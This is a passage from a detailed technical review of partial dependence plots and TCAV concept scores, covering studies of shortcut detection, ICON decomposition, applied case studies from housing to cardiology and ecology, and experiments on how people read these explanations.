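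They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict, because a network can combine many weak cues into a reliable answer. If eleven independent cues each point to the right scene 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 92% of the time. A network could therefore use partial evidence of toilets without being able to detect toilets well. Low learnability is better seen as a reason to distrust the CAV, because a classifier that barely recognises a concept is unlikely to have found the concept's direction.

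They also recommend taking examples from pictures similar to the network's training data. This is sensible but often difficult, since few large collections have labelled concepts. They note that they tested TCAV's CAVs on only one network.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

TCAV could be most valuable for finding shortcuts before a model goes into use. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tested whether it finds them. The experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class.

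They confirmed directly that the networks had learned the shortcut. They took pictures that a network had not assigned to the chosen class, added the signal and counted how many switched to that class. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and every class.

When the tester included the right concept, TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes. It performed poorly at revealing the blur, even when the tester knew to look for it. The switching test had already established that these networks relied on blur, so the method was at fault, though the result does not show which part of it failed. The CAV may not have captured blur, or a small step along it may not have reflected the effect of blurring a whole background.

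Adebayo and colleagues then left the shortcut out of the list of concepts. An auditor might still notice a problem if the scores for ordinary medical concepts looked strange, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between those scores in networks with and without a shortcut. With only a few concepts, their test could have missed a modest difference. But it also gave TCAV an advantage, because auditors rarely have a normal version of the same network for comparison.

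By definition, TCAV scores only the concepts that someone chooses to test. The result is therefore evidence against using a list of harmless scores as proof that a network has no shortcuts, but it does not cast doubt on the accuracy of the individual scores. TCAV also rarely produced false alarms about the planted signals in normal networks, whereas saliency methods often highlighted a tag that the network did not use.

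A study with 200 participants led to the same conclusion. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation. Among those who saw TCAV scores, it was 3 without a warning about possible shortcuts and 2 with one. Of the three kinds of explanation in the study, only TCAV led people to reject the faulty classifier, and only after a warning.

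*Post hoc Explanations* tested only a few methods, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. For TCAV, the practical approach is to test many plausible artefacts. False positives then matter more, because each extra concept is another chance of a false alarm.

### An artefact the network had never seen

*ICON decomposition* looks for such false alarms and proposes an alternative to CAVs. It starts from the possibility that a linear classifier can detect a concept from a layer only because the concept correlates with something else the layer represents. For example, if most pictures with a ruler show melanoma, a classifier can predict the presence of a ruler from signs of melanoma.

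ICON considers all the concepts together. It takes the total variance of a layer's activations over a set of audit images and divides it among the concepts, the outcome (such as the diagnosis) and an unexplained remainder:

1. Find a weighted sum of the concepts and outcome, and a weighted sum of the activations, that vary together as strongly as possible. This technique is called partial least squares.
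2. Remove what this pair explains and look for another pair in what is left. Stop when a new pair adds very little.
3. In each pair, rank the concepts and outcome by the size of their weights. Use them in that order, one at a time, to predict the activation sum, and credit each with the variance it explains beyond those before it.
4. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs, taking into account how much of the layer's variance each pair represents.

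Suppose one pair's activation sum accounts for half of the layer's variance. On its own, "melanoma" explains 60% of that sum and "ruler" explains 40%, but together they explain only 62% because they overlap. If "melanoma" has the larger weight, ICON credits it with the full 60% and "ruler" with the remaining 2%. Halving these gives their shares of the layer's variance, 30% and 1%. If "ruler" came first, the shares would be 20% for "ruler" and 11% for "melanoma". The data cannot determine how to divide the overlap, and ICON's rule of assigning it to the stronger variable is a convention for avoiding false alarms.

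The first test used simulated images in which the position, colour and intensity of simple shapes depended on 15 concepts. Another 85 concepts had no influence on the images, but 60 of these were correlated with one of the 15. The true importance of a concept was the share of a layer's variance that resulted from changing it in the simulation. ICON's median errors across 90 networks were 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. The best of seven other methods, which included linear probes and two versions of TCAV, had errors of 0.52 and 0.39.

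As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts increased roughly tenfold, while ICON's estimate hardly changed. This is strong evidence against using probes to judge importance, but weaker evidence against TCAV, because the test defines true importance as a share of variance, which ICON estimates and TCAV does not. The paper acknowledges that part of the measured error comes from this difference in scales.

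The second test used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers removed all pictures with a visible microscope lens, then added an artificial lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures used for training. As this percentage rose, the networks relied more on the lens, and its share in the logits, as measured by ICON, rose from about 0% to 43%. This is its share of the total for nine artefacts and nine diagnostic classes, excluding the unexplained part.

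They then examined the network trained on pictures without a lens, using audit pictures in which the lens was increasingly common in melanoma cases. ICON's figure for the lens was below 1% in the last two layers every time. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation to as much as 12%. Both versions of TCAV gave high figures that varied without a clear trend. In a similar test with a timestamp that was absent from all the networks' training pictures, ICON's figure again stayed below 1%. TCAV's figure varied between 0.5% and 11% with ordinary CAVs and stayed at about 9% with CAVs based on differences of averages.

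The probe's rising figure is consistent with it predicting the lens from signs of melanoma. A CAV trained on the same pictures could also point partly towards melanoma, and a step along it would then raise the melanoma logit. That would be a fault of the CAV and its examples, and inserting the lens equally often into pictures of every class should reduce it. But TCAV's figures did not follow the correlation, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

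The way the comparison uses TCAV scores probably contributes. It converts a score q into |q − 0.5| / 0.5, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and both 0 and 1 become 1. One of the two layers tested is the logits, where the gradient is the same for every image and every TCAV score is therefore 0 or 1. The conversion gives every concept at that layer the maximum importance, so each of the 18 artefacts and classes would have a share of 5.6%, including an artefact that does not matter at all. The experiment is a good warning against using TCAV scores this way, but it is weaker evidence about scores from earlier layers.

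It also assumes that a network cannot depend on something it never saw in training. The network cannot have learned the lens as a sign of melanoma, but it might still respond to the lens, because a dark ring around a lesion could resemble a pattern it did learn. If adding the lens raised the melanoma logit, a high TCAV score would be faithful.

ICON measures how much variance a concept explains, while TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to the concept, so their results can differ even when both are correct. A lens can explain much of a layer's variance even if the melanoma logit does not depend on the neurons that the lens changes. ICON addresses this by tracking a concept through the layers. In the network trained without lens images, the lens was detectable in the early layers but no longer detectable by the logits layer.

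The two quantities differ even in the logits. Suppose a lens adds 10 to the melanoma logit but appears in only one picture in 1,000, and everything else gives the logit a variance of 4. The lens explains only about 2% of the variance, although it would determine the diagnosis in many of the pictures where it appears. If it appeared in half of the pictures, it would explain 86%, even though the network is the same. ICON's shares also have no sign, so they do not show whether a concept raises or lowers the logit.

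If an artefact can be drawn, such as a lens or a timestamp, the auditor can test for it more directly than with either method by adding it to ordinary pictures and measuring how much the logit changes. Adebayo and colleagues did much the same to confirm that their networks had learned the planted signals.

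## What the two methods have shown on real models

A real model has no known formula or planted shortcut to check explanations against, so analysts have to compare them with what experts believe or run a separate test. Agreement with experts is weak evidence. Analysts often choose features and concepts because experts already think they matter, and they may adjust the settings until the results look sensible. A surprising result is stronger evidence if a separate test confirms it, because the analysts' choices are unlikely to have produced it.

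### House prices and junk mail

A standard teaching example for PDPs uses 1990 census data on 20,460 neighbourhoods in California. A boosted tree model predicts each neighbourhood's median house value from eight features, including median income, location and average occupancy (people per household). On held-out neighbourhoods, its predictions are off by $31,000 on average, compared with $89,000 for always guessing the overall median.

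The PDP for income rises almost in a straight line over most of the data, while the curve for occupancy mostly falls. The scikit-learn documentation repeats the example with its own boosted model and shows the same two trends. The curves are therefore repeatable, but a similar model trained on the same data would probably repeat any mistakes in the first model too.

The PDP for house age is nearly flat, although splits on age improve the trees' fit more than a flat curve would suggest. This mismatch led the analysts to make a joint plot of age and occupancy. In neighbourhoods with more than two people per household, age hardly affects the predicted value, but below two it has a strong effect. The analysts noticed the problem only because they calculated importance from the trees' splits, since a score calculated from the PDP would have been low too.

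Some features belong in one plot because they are strongly correlated. Longitude and latitude are an example, since California runs from north-west to south-east. A PDP for latitude alone would combine San Francisco's longitude with San Diego's latitude, which is a point in the Pacific. The joint plot can leave out such places, and it shows a large premium near the coast, especially around the Bay Area and between Los Angeles and San Diego.

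A boosted spam filter shows how a PDP can reveal a shortcut. The predicted odds of spam fall as the word "hp" becomes more frequent. A joint plot shows that exclamation marks raise the odds strongly in messages that hardly mention "hp", but make little difference in messages that mention it often. The genuine messages came from people at Hewlett-Packard, so the word mostly identifies where the recipients worked. The curve describes the model accurately and would be a useful warning to another company that wanted to use the filter, but that company would still need to run the filter on its own mail to find out how well it works there.

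### Deep-sea fish

The ecologists John Leathwick and Jane Elith provided a model of where trawlers catch the black oreo, a deep-sea fish, around New Zealand. The model uses boosted trees to predict the chance of a catch from features of the water and the trawl. Its data cover about 17,000 trawls from 1979 to 2005, of which 2,353 caught the fish. On held-out trawls, the model had an AUC of 0.98, and a generalized additive model (GAM) had an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

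Temperature and salinity both depend strongly on depth, so before training, the researchers replaced each with the difference between its measured value and the value expected at that depth. The PDP for temperature then compares water that is unusually cold for its depth with water that is unusually warm, and computing it no longer requires pairing surface temperatures with a depth of one kilometre.

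This also changes what the PDP for depth means. If depth increases while the temperature difference stays fixed, the temperature itself falls as it normally would. The curve therefore includes the effect of colder water at greater depths, which a PDP from a model with raw temperatures would leave out.

The plots showed that the fish had a well-defined depth range and were caught more often in colder water. The researchers then mapped the predictions for the whole region, assuming the same trawl speed, distance and mesh size everywhere so that places could be compared. This is the overwriting step of a PDP without the averaging. This use of PDPs leads to claims that new trawls could disprove, about both the depth range and the map.

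### Forty-six features that overlap

Features cannot always be adjusted before training. *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (Brenning, 2021) changes only the plots. Its case study is a random forest that detects rock glaciers, slow-moving masses of rock and ice, at 1,000 locations in the Andes of central Chile. The model uses six terrain features and 40 texture measures from satellite images. The texture measures overlap heavily. For a typical one, the strongest correlation with another feature is 0.92.

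The forest is right about 80% of the time, but 46 separate curves gave no clear picture of how it works. One reason is that a model can rely a little on each of many similar features. If a prediction were the average of 40 nearly identical features, each feature's PDP would have a slope of only 1/40, although raising all 40 by one unit would raise the prediction by one unit.

Brenning therefore used principal components, which are weighted sums of the features, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. The first two captured 72% of the variation in the textures. To draw a curve for a component, the analyst changes its value, keeps the other components fixed, converts the result back into the original features and runs the unchanged model on them. The published curves are ALE plots, but the same conversion works for PDPs.

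The first component measured how striped the ground looked, and higher values raised the predicted probability of a rock glacier. This makes sense, because rock glaciers have ridges and furrows. The agreement is only modest evidence, though, since "striped" is an expert's interpretation of a weighted sum. Using components also reduces extrapolation because they are uncorrelated, but it doesn't eliminate it, since some combinations of their values may still never occur.

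### A misdiagnosed flat curve in insurance

Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues (2022), in *Model Transparency and Interpretability*, recommend PDPs and related methods for checking insurers' pricing models. Several of them worked in the industry, at the consultancy Milliman and the reinsurer SCOR. To show where PDPs go wrong, they trained a random forest on 1,000 artificial rows from the formula

y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2·[x3 > 0] + noise

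where the bracket equals 1 if x3 is positive and 0 otherwise. The PDP for x2 was almost flat, although x2 has a large effect on the outcome. Delcaillau and colleagues blame correlation between the features and suggest an ALE plot instead.

This diagnosis is wrong, because the three features were generated independently. The slope for x2 is +5 when x3 is positive and −5 when x3 is negative, so the two cancel in the PDP. The remedy is ICE curves, because an ALE plot would be flat too. The mistake could mislead an actuary if a pricing model raised premiums with engine power for young drivers and lowered them for older ones. After seeing a flat PDP and then a flat ALE plot, the actuary might conclude that the model ignores engine power.

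### Zebras, dumbbells and aprons

Kim and colleagues first tried TCAV on two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and its successor Inception V3. Many of the results were unsurprising. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. "Dotted" also had a high score for zebras in one layer, but it failed the significance test. These experiments show that TCAV can give sensible results for concepts that are not among a network's classes. They are weaker evidence that it would reveal something unexpected.

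For dumbbells, "arms" was the most important of the concepts tested. This result has some independent support. In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev and others generated pictures that strongly activated a network's dumbbell neuron, and these showed an arm holding the dumbbell. That finding may have given researchers the idea to test "arms". But the 2015 method doesn't use concept examples, so a badly chosen set of arm pictures could not have caused both results.

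Stock and Cisse found in 2017 that image classifiers associated ping-pong balls with people of a particular race. Kim and colleagues confirmed this association by comparing TCAV scores for concepts representing four racial groups. The association was stronger in layers closer to the output, whereas stripes already influenced the zebra logit in earlier layers.

The high "female" score for aprons is less certain, because it has no such independent check and the CAV may partly represent clothing, pose or background. Someone could test this by editing photographs to show the same apron on a man and on a woman, then comparing the logits.

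*E-TCAV* has a similar example with photographs of faces, where "necktie" scores close to 1 for the class of people who are not blond. The paper treats this as evidence that its CAVs point in the right direction. But a necktie has no effect on hair colour, so the network has probably linked both to being a man. A CAV that represented "man" instead of "necktie" could score just as high, so the score doesn't show which concept the CAV represents.

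A small experiment in the appendix of Kim and colleagues' paper is a better check, because the right answer differs between two sets of images that the network puts in the same class. They altered random noise and ordinary photographs so that the network classified them as zebras with at least 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for these images looked different from those for real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest that unusual scores might help to detect images altered to fool a network, but acknowledge that this is not yet enough for a defence.

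### Grading eye disease

Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). They chose concepts that doctors use for grading, such as tiny aneurysms and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the concepts that doctors consider relevant and a low score to one that they consider irrelevant. Including an irrelevant concept makes the test fairer, because the method could have failed by scoring it highly. Still, agreement with doctors doesn't guarantee a good model. Laser scars come from earlier treatment, so a network that relied on them might recognise treated patients and miss untreated ones.

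Surprisingly, aneurysms more typical of grade 2 had a relatively high score for grade 1. Kim and colleagues considered this consistent with the model's tendency to over-grade mild cases, and the doctor who advised them wanted to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

This case is stronger than most because the grading errors are evidence from outside TCAV. But the errors fit the score less well than they appear to. A step that raises the grade 1 logit would, by itself, make the network more likely to choose grade 1. It would lead to over-grading only if it raised the grade 2 logit more.

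For example, the network moves towards grade 2 if the step raises the grade 1 logit by 1 and the grade 2 logit by 3, and towards grade 1 if the two increases are swapped. The TCAV score for grade 1 is the same in both cases. The doctor's correction could make the over-grading worse, because it would lower the grade 1 logit for patients with aneurysms and leave the grade 2 logit unchanged. Computing the concept sensitivity of the difference between the two logits would show directly which grade the step favours.

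### Weak hearts and polyps

TCAV is still uncommon in medicine. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, suggests that the need to collect examples for each concept may be one reason. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that TCAV's reliability depends heavily on the quality, number and variety of these examples.

In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) took their examples from a public collection of labelled electrocardiograms. They studied software that detects weak hearts, meaning those whose main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. In 681 patients at a Korean hospital, the software found 90% of the 98 weak hearts and correctly cleared 94% of the other patients. Several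 of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

They tested nine concepts, all of them known signs of a higher risk of heart failure. In the first of the network's four blocks of layers, these were some of the scores:

| Concept | TCAV score |
|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block (a delayed signal to the left side of the heart) | 0.984 |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter (abnormal rhythms) | 0.974 |
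| Abnormal T wave | 0.964 |
| Abnormal Q wave | 0.926 |
| Prolonged QT interval | 0.922 |
| Left axis deviation | 0.816 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model "primarily relied on" well-established signs like these. The scores do not support a claim this strong, because they do not measure the size of each effect, and the model could rely more on something that nobody tested.

The choice of concepts is a bigger problem, because doctors would expect every concept on the list to matter. Random recordings had little importance in the first and last blocks, but the list included no ordinary finding that doctors consider irrelevant to a weak heart. The nine results also overlap, since one concept was "conduction disorder" and bundle branch blocks are conduction disorders. A simple separate test would compare the software's output for patients with and without left bundle branch block who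 have the same pumping strength.

Six concepts had their highest TCAV scores in the first block, so the researchers chose that layer and used its activations to sort the 123 recordings that the software had flagged into five groups. One group of 13 had the fastest heart rates and many cases of atrial fibrillation, while another had unusually long electrical signals. These differences may be useful to cardiologists. But a high TCAV score does not show that a layer is the best one for grouping patients, because it does not measure how clearly the layer separates different kinds of recording.

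*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, another medical study from 2025, tested a network that classifies images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. The concept "polyp" scored 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class with all 20 pairs of example sets. But every abnormal test image contained a polyp and no normal one did, so the concept was almost the same as the class. The result for "instrument", which was not significant, is a little more useful than the polyp result, because the network could easily have learned to use medical instruments in the images as a shortcut.

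### Insects and landscapes

de la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*, used TCAV to learn about ecology. They set 234 sticky traps at five sites in France and recorded whether each caught any stoneflies or caddisflies, whose larvae live in water. They then trained three networks to predict this from drone images of the land around the trap. To explain the networks, they collected 653 image patches for 15 concepts, such as woodland and maize, and computed each CAV as a difference of averages.

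These are some of the scores for the class "insect present", with each network's AUC in the first row:

| | Stoneflies: small convolutional network | Stoneflies: ResNet-50 | Stoneflies: transformer | Caddisflies: small convolutional network | Caddisflies: ResNet-50 | Caddisflies: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Woodland | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
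| Wetland | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Hedgerow | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Streams and ditches | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Surface water | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Wheat | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Road | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Building | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

Natural features mostly raised the logit for stoneflies, while crops and buildings lowered it. De la Brosse and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier research. They also note that most scores indicated the same direction of effect in all three networks, and they regard this consistency as support for the results.

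The scores probably contain less information than this suggests. For stoneflies, 13 of the 15 concepts scored exactly 0.90 or 0.10 in ResNet-50. If the gradients for all the images lay along a single line, pointing one way for 90% of the images and the opposite way for the rest, every concept would score 0.90 or 0.10, depending only on which way its CAV pointed along that line. The network may be responding to one broad contrast, such as trees against open fields, in which case all 13 scores reflect that same contrast.

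The remaining scores fit this explanation. "Streams and ditches" scored 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across 500 runs. If 86% of the runs scored 0.90 and the other 14% scored 0.10, the mean and standard deviation would be the same. The lower score would then mean that the direction of the effect was uncertain, not that the effect was slightly weaker.

De la Brosse and colleagues also changed one setting because the results then made more ecological sense, which makes the agreement with experts weaker evidence that the network has learned ecology. The version of TCAV they adopted normally counts a concept sensitivity only if it exceeds 0.05, and they lowered this threshold to zero. The choice is defensible, since zero is the usual threshold for TCAV.

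The most surprising finding was that roads and buildings seemed to favour caddisflies in the two more accurate networks. The researchers propose this as a hypothesis for further study, which is a sensible use of TCAV. But in the small convolutional network, roads and buildings also scored above 0.5 for "insect absent", and a step that raises both logits need not change the prediction. It would be worth checking which logit rises more before testing the hypothesis in the field.

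The result for surface water conflicted most clearly with expectations, because surface water lowered the logit for stoneflies although the insects emerge from fresh water. de la Brosse and colleagues suspect that the drone's laser measurements work poorly over water and that trees often hide it from the camera. But stonefly larvae live mostly in running water, so a low score for ponds might be correct. One could plausibly explain either result, which is another reason why agreement with experts is weak evidence. The researchers conclude that such methods explain only the model, not the ecological processes.

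The weakest network, the transformer for caddisflies, had an AUC of only 0.66, and most of its TCAV scores were 0.00. The researchers call the ecological insights from such a model meaningless, but the scores could still describe the poor model faithfully.

### Other uses of concept directions

Researchers also use concept directions without scoring a class. In language models, they can add a direction to the activations to steer the text, for example towards a more positive tone. In models that combine images and text, they can use a direction to search for pictures. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) alters chest X-rays by moving an image's internal representation along a CAV and turning the result back into a picture. CAVs from different X-ray collections were similar, unlike the nearly perpendicular ones that Ramaswamy and colleagues found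 for photographs of scenes, possibly because chest X-rays vary much less than photographs. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) looks for medical images that contain an artefact by ranking them by how far their activations lie along the artefact's direction. CAVs generally did this better than single neurons.

Ranking images by a concept direction shows whether the direction can detect the concept, and people can check the result by looking at the images. Steering shows that a large step along the direction can change the output. Neither shows how often a small step would raise the logit for ordinary members of a class, which is what a TCAV score measures, so success at searching or steering does not validate the score.

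### Official guidance

In NIST's 2021 report, Phillips and colleagues recommend PDPs for seeing whether the relationship between a feature and the prediction is linear or more complex, and ICE curves for checking whether the same relationship holds for each row. They describe TCAV's use only on image classifiers, for example to study the influence of colours. They also warn that people can manipulate explanations to hide a model's biases. A developer's own PDP or TCAV score is therefore more convincing if an outside tester can recompute it with features or concepts that the developer did not choose.

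## What people understand from the two explanations

A faithful explanation does little good if people misread it. Researchers have tested whether people like an explanation, whether they can use it to predict what a model will do, and whether it helps them make better decisions. An explanation that does well on one of these tests won't necessarily do well on the others. Few studies have applied any of them to PDPs or TCAV scores.

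### Saliency maps and the missing TCAV group

Kim and colleagues tested two of the networks from their caption experiment with 50 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant looked at saliency maps for one network, four pictures at a time. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network from 1 to 10, and how confident they were from 1 to 5.

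The participants picked the more important cue 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment compared two kinds of saliency map, and whenever one kind led people to the right cue, the other did not. So part of the problem may be the maps rather than how people read them.

None of the participants saw a TCAV score, so the study shows a weakness of saliency maps but doesn't show that people understand TCAV better. A fair comparison would show the scores to a second group. That group would probably do well, because they would only have to pick the higher of two numbers. Explaining what a score of 0.8 means would be harder, since people could easily mistake it for the concept's share of the logit.

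The study of dog classifiers with planted shortcuts showed people TCAV scores and measured whether they would recommend a classifier. That is closer to measuring a decision than measuring understanding.

### Letting an algorithm find the concepts

TCAV normally relies on someone to think of a concept and collect examples of it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE that does both automatically for a given class:

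1. Take about 50 pictures of the class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures.
2. Resize each segment to the size the network expects, run it through the network and record its activation at one layer.
3. Group segments with similar activations, and discard those that fit their group poorly. Each remaining group is a concept.
4. Compute a TCAV score for each concept, using its segments as the concept examples.

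The most important concept for basketball pictures was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. ACE can therefore reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, although it would probably miss one that depends on how the parts of a picture are arranged.

The groups come without names, so people have to recognise what each one shows. In the first test, about 30 people tried to find the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts, compared with 17% for guessing.

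In the second test, 30 people saw four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 96% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Two readers of the same TCAV score could therefore expect different behaviour from the network, because a network that relies on faces may be more likely to fail on people seen from behind than one that relies on whole bodies.

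Researchers still use these tests, but spotting the odd image doesn't prove that people see the intended concept. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives an example in which the odd image is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Its 72 participants also had to name concepts. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used an odd-one-out test with 42 people and asked another 24 to predict the model's output. The prediction task is a better test of what people learn about the model, since a group of examples can be coherent without showing people how the model uses the concept.

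### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested people on explanations that add up weights for the objects in a picture. A bed might add 4.2 to the "bedroom" score, and a sofa might subtract 1.3. The 125 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, each looked at ten pictures. Three groups ticked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and a program turned the ticks into scores for four kinds of scene. They then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

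| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | not tested | 60.0% |

Concepts gave little or no advantage over examples. The largest difference was 4.8 percentage points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points if the groups were about equal in size.

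For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the accuracy in the table from the participants' ticks, taking the scene with the highest score as the answer, rather than from the participants' own final choices. The accuracy therefore measures how well people spot objects, not whether they understand the weights.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of what people preferred. When people chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, and could see how often each matched the network's prediction, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The study doesn't show that people's ability suddenly drops at 32, because they already recognised fewer concepts with 16 than with 8, and nobody did the picture task with more than 32.

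TCAV reports a separate score for each concept, so readers don't have to check off objects or add up weights. A short list of scores is probably still easier to read, but an analyst looking for shortcuts in a model may need to test far more concepts than readers want to see. The analyst can show only the most relevant scores and state how many concepts they tested.

### Pathologists searching with concept directions

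*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a search tool using CAVs that a Google group including several of TCAV's inventors gave to doctors. SMILY finds past tissue images that resemble a new one by comparing the activations they produce in a neural network. Doctors can refine a search by cropping the image, marking good results or moving sliders for concepts such as "fused glands". Each slider moves the search along a CAV.

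The sliders worked well in a blind test. Pathologists rated the presence of the desired concept at 5.4 out of 7 in results found with a slider and 2.6 in results found without one. Another pathologist, who saw the results without the concepts' names, correctly identified most of the concepts. For "fused glands", this pathologist also named three other concepts, two of which are biologically related to it.

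Early users misunderstood what the opposite of a CAV means. When they moved the slider away from "fused glands", they expected to see separate glands, but some results contained no glands at all because the CAV contrasted fused glands with random images that lacked them. Cai and colleagues fixed the problem by replacing the random images with examples of the opposing concept, as relative TCAV does. Readers of TCAV scores could make the same mistake by taking a low score for "fused glands" to mean that separate glands raise the logit.

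In the main study, 12 pathologists each assessed six prostate images that earlier pathologists had disagreed about. They used SMILY for three and a conventional list of similar images for the other three. On seven-point scales, they rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7) and the tool as more capable (6.0 against 4.7). They also reported less effort with SMILY, and all 12 preferred it.

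The pathologists' diagnoses, however, were not significantly more accurate. With only 36 assessments per tool, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, and Cai and colleagues note that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. The results show that pathologists liked and trusted the tool more, but not that it improved their decisions. It is also unclear how much the CAVs contributed, because SMILY had other search tools. The study did not measure how well doctors understand TCAV scores.

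### Few studies of partial dependence plots

Controlled studies of how people read PDPs are rare, although the method is much older than TCAV. Josua Krause and others introduced an early interactive tool, Prospector, in 2016. According to Britton, it uses partial dependence curves to let people create counterfactuals by altering a data row. Britton observed in 2019 that most evaluations of such tools consisted of the makers' own examples or qualitative feedback. *How Much Can We See?* (2019) reported no known research on how well people can combine more than two PDPs, even though most models have more than two features.

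*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested PDPs with ten novices and ten experts in machine learning, using software that offers PDPs and two other explanations without any programming. Participants watched a video on how to display and interpret the plot, then had to display it themselves and interpret it aloud. They succeeded 90% of the time. The paper doesn't say how good an interpretation had to be to count as a success, so the result mainly shows that the software was easy to use.

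The participants also rated the explanations highly. One of the highest ratings was for the statement that the explanations "show me how accurate [the model] is". A PDP can't show this, because its calculation doesn't use the true outcomes. The participants rated all three explanations together, and one of the others does measure how much the model's performance drops when a feature is shuffled. Even so, their strong agreement may partly reflect a misunderstanding. Abarca and colleagues also report that the explanations increased confidence in the model, but the study had no comparison group that saw no explanations.

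Studies of similar plots have also focused on how people experience them. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), people ranked the curves of additive models and rated the mental effort of reading them. In a test of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for displaying interactions, all the participants were experienced in machine learning and all but one knew PDPs well, but they still found the display of interaction effects the hardest part to understand. Adding interactions to a plot can correct a misleading PDP, but this result suggests that it may also make the plot harder to read.

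### What people read into an ICE curve

The best measurements of misreading come from research on ICE curves. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) used a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit limit from six features. The researchers first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them the curves for one applicant. All nine could tell from a curve whether raising a feature would raise the applicant's score, but they also judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its curve and assumed that the same trends applied to other applicants.

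Showing people other explanations as well did not reliably correct these mistakes. One person inferred the most important features from the ICE curves, saw that a feature importance chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, half of them with ICE curves. Each person answered ten questions about two new applicants and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the correct answer to six of the questions. Some participants practised with a chatbot before the test but could not use it during the test.

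| Help before the test | Correct on all questions | Correct when the curves could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| A short note about the curves | 40.1% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that explained what the curves could not show | 49.2% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also gave a suitable explanation | 72.0% | 60.6% |

Going by the first row, people with only the note answered about three-quarters of the other four questions correctly. They could read the curves, but seldom noticed when the curves didn't contain the answer. The better chatbot helped a lot, yet people who had used it did not rate the curves as significantly easier to understand. People's own ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether they understand an explanation.

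The two chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, so some of their improvement may come from extra practice. Extra practice can't explain the large gap between the two chatbots, because those groups spent almost the same amount of time.

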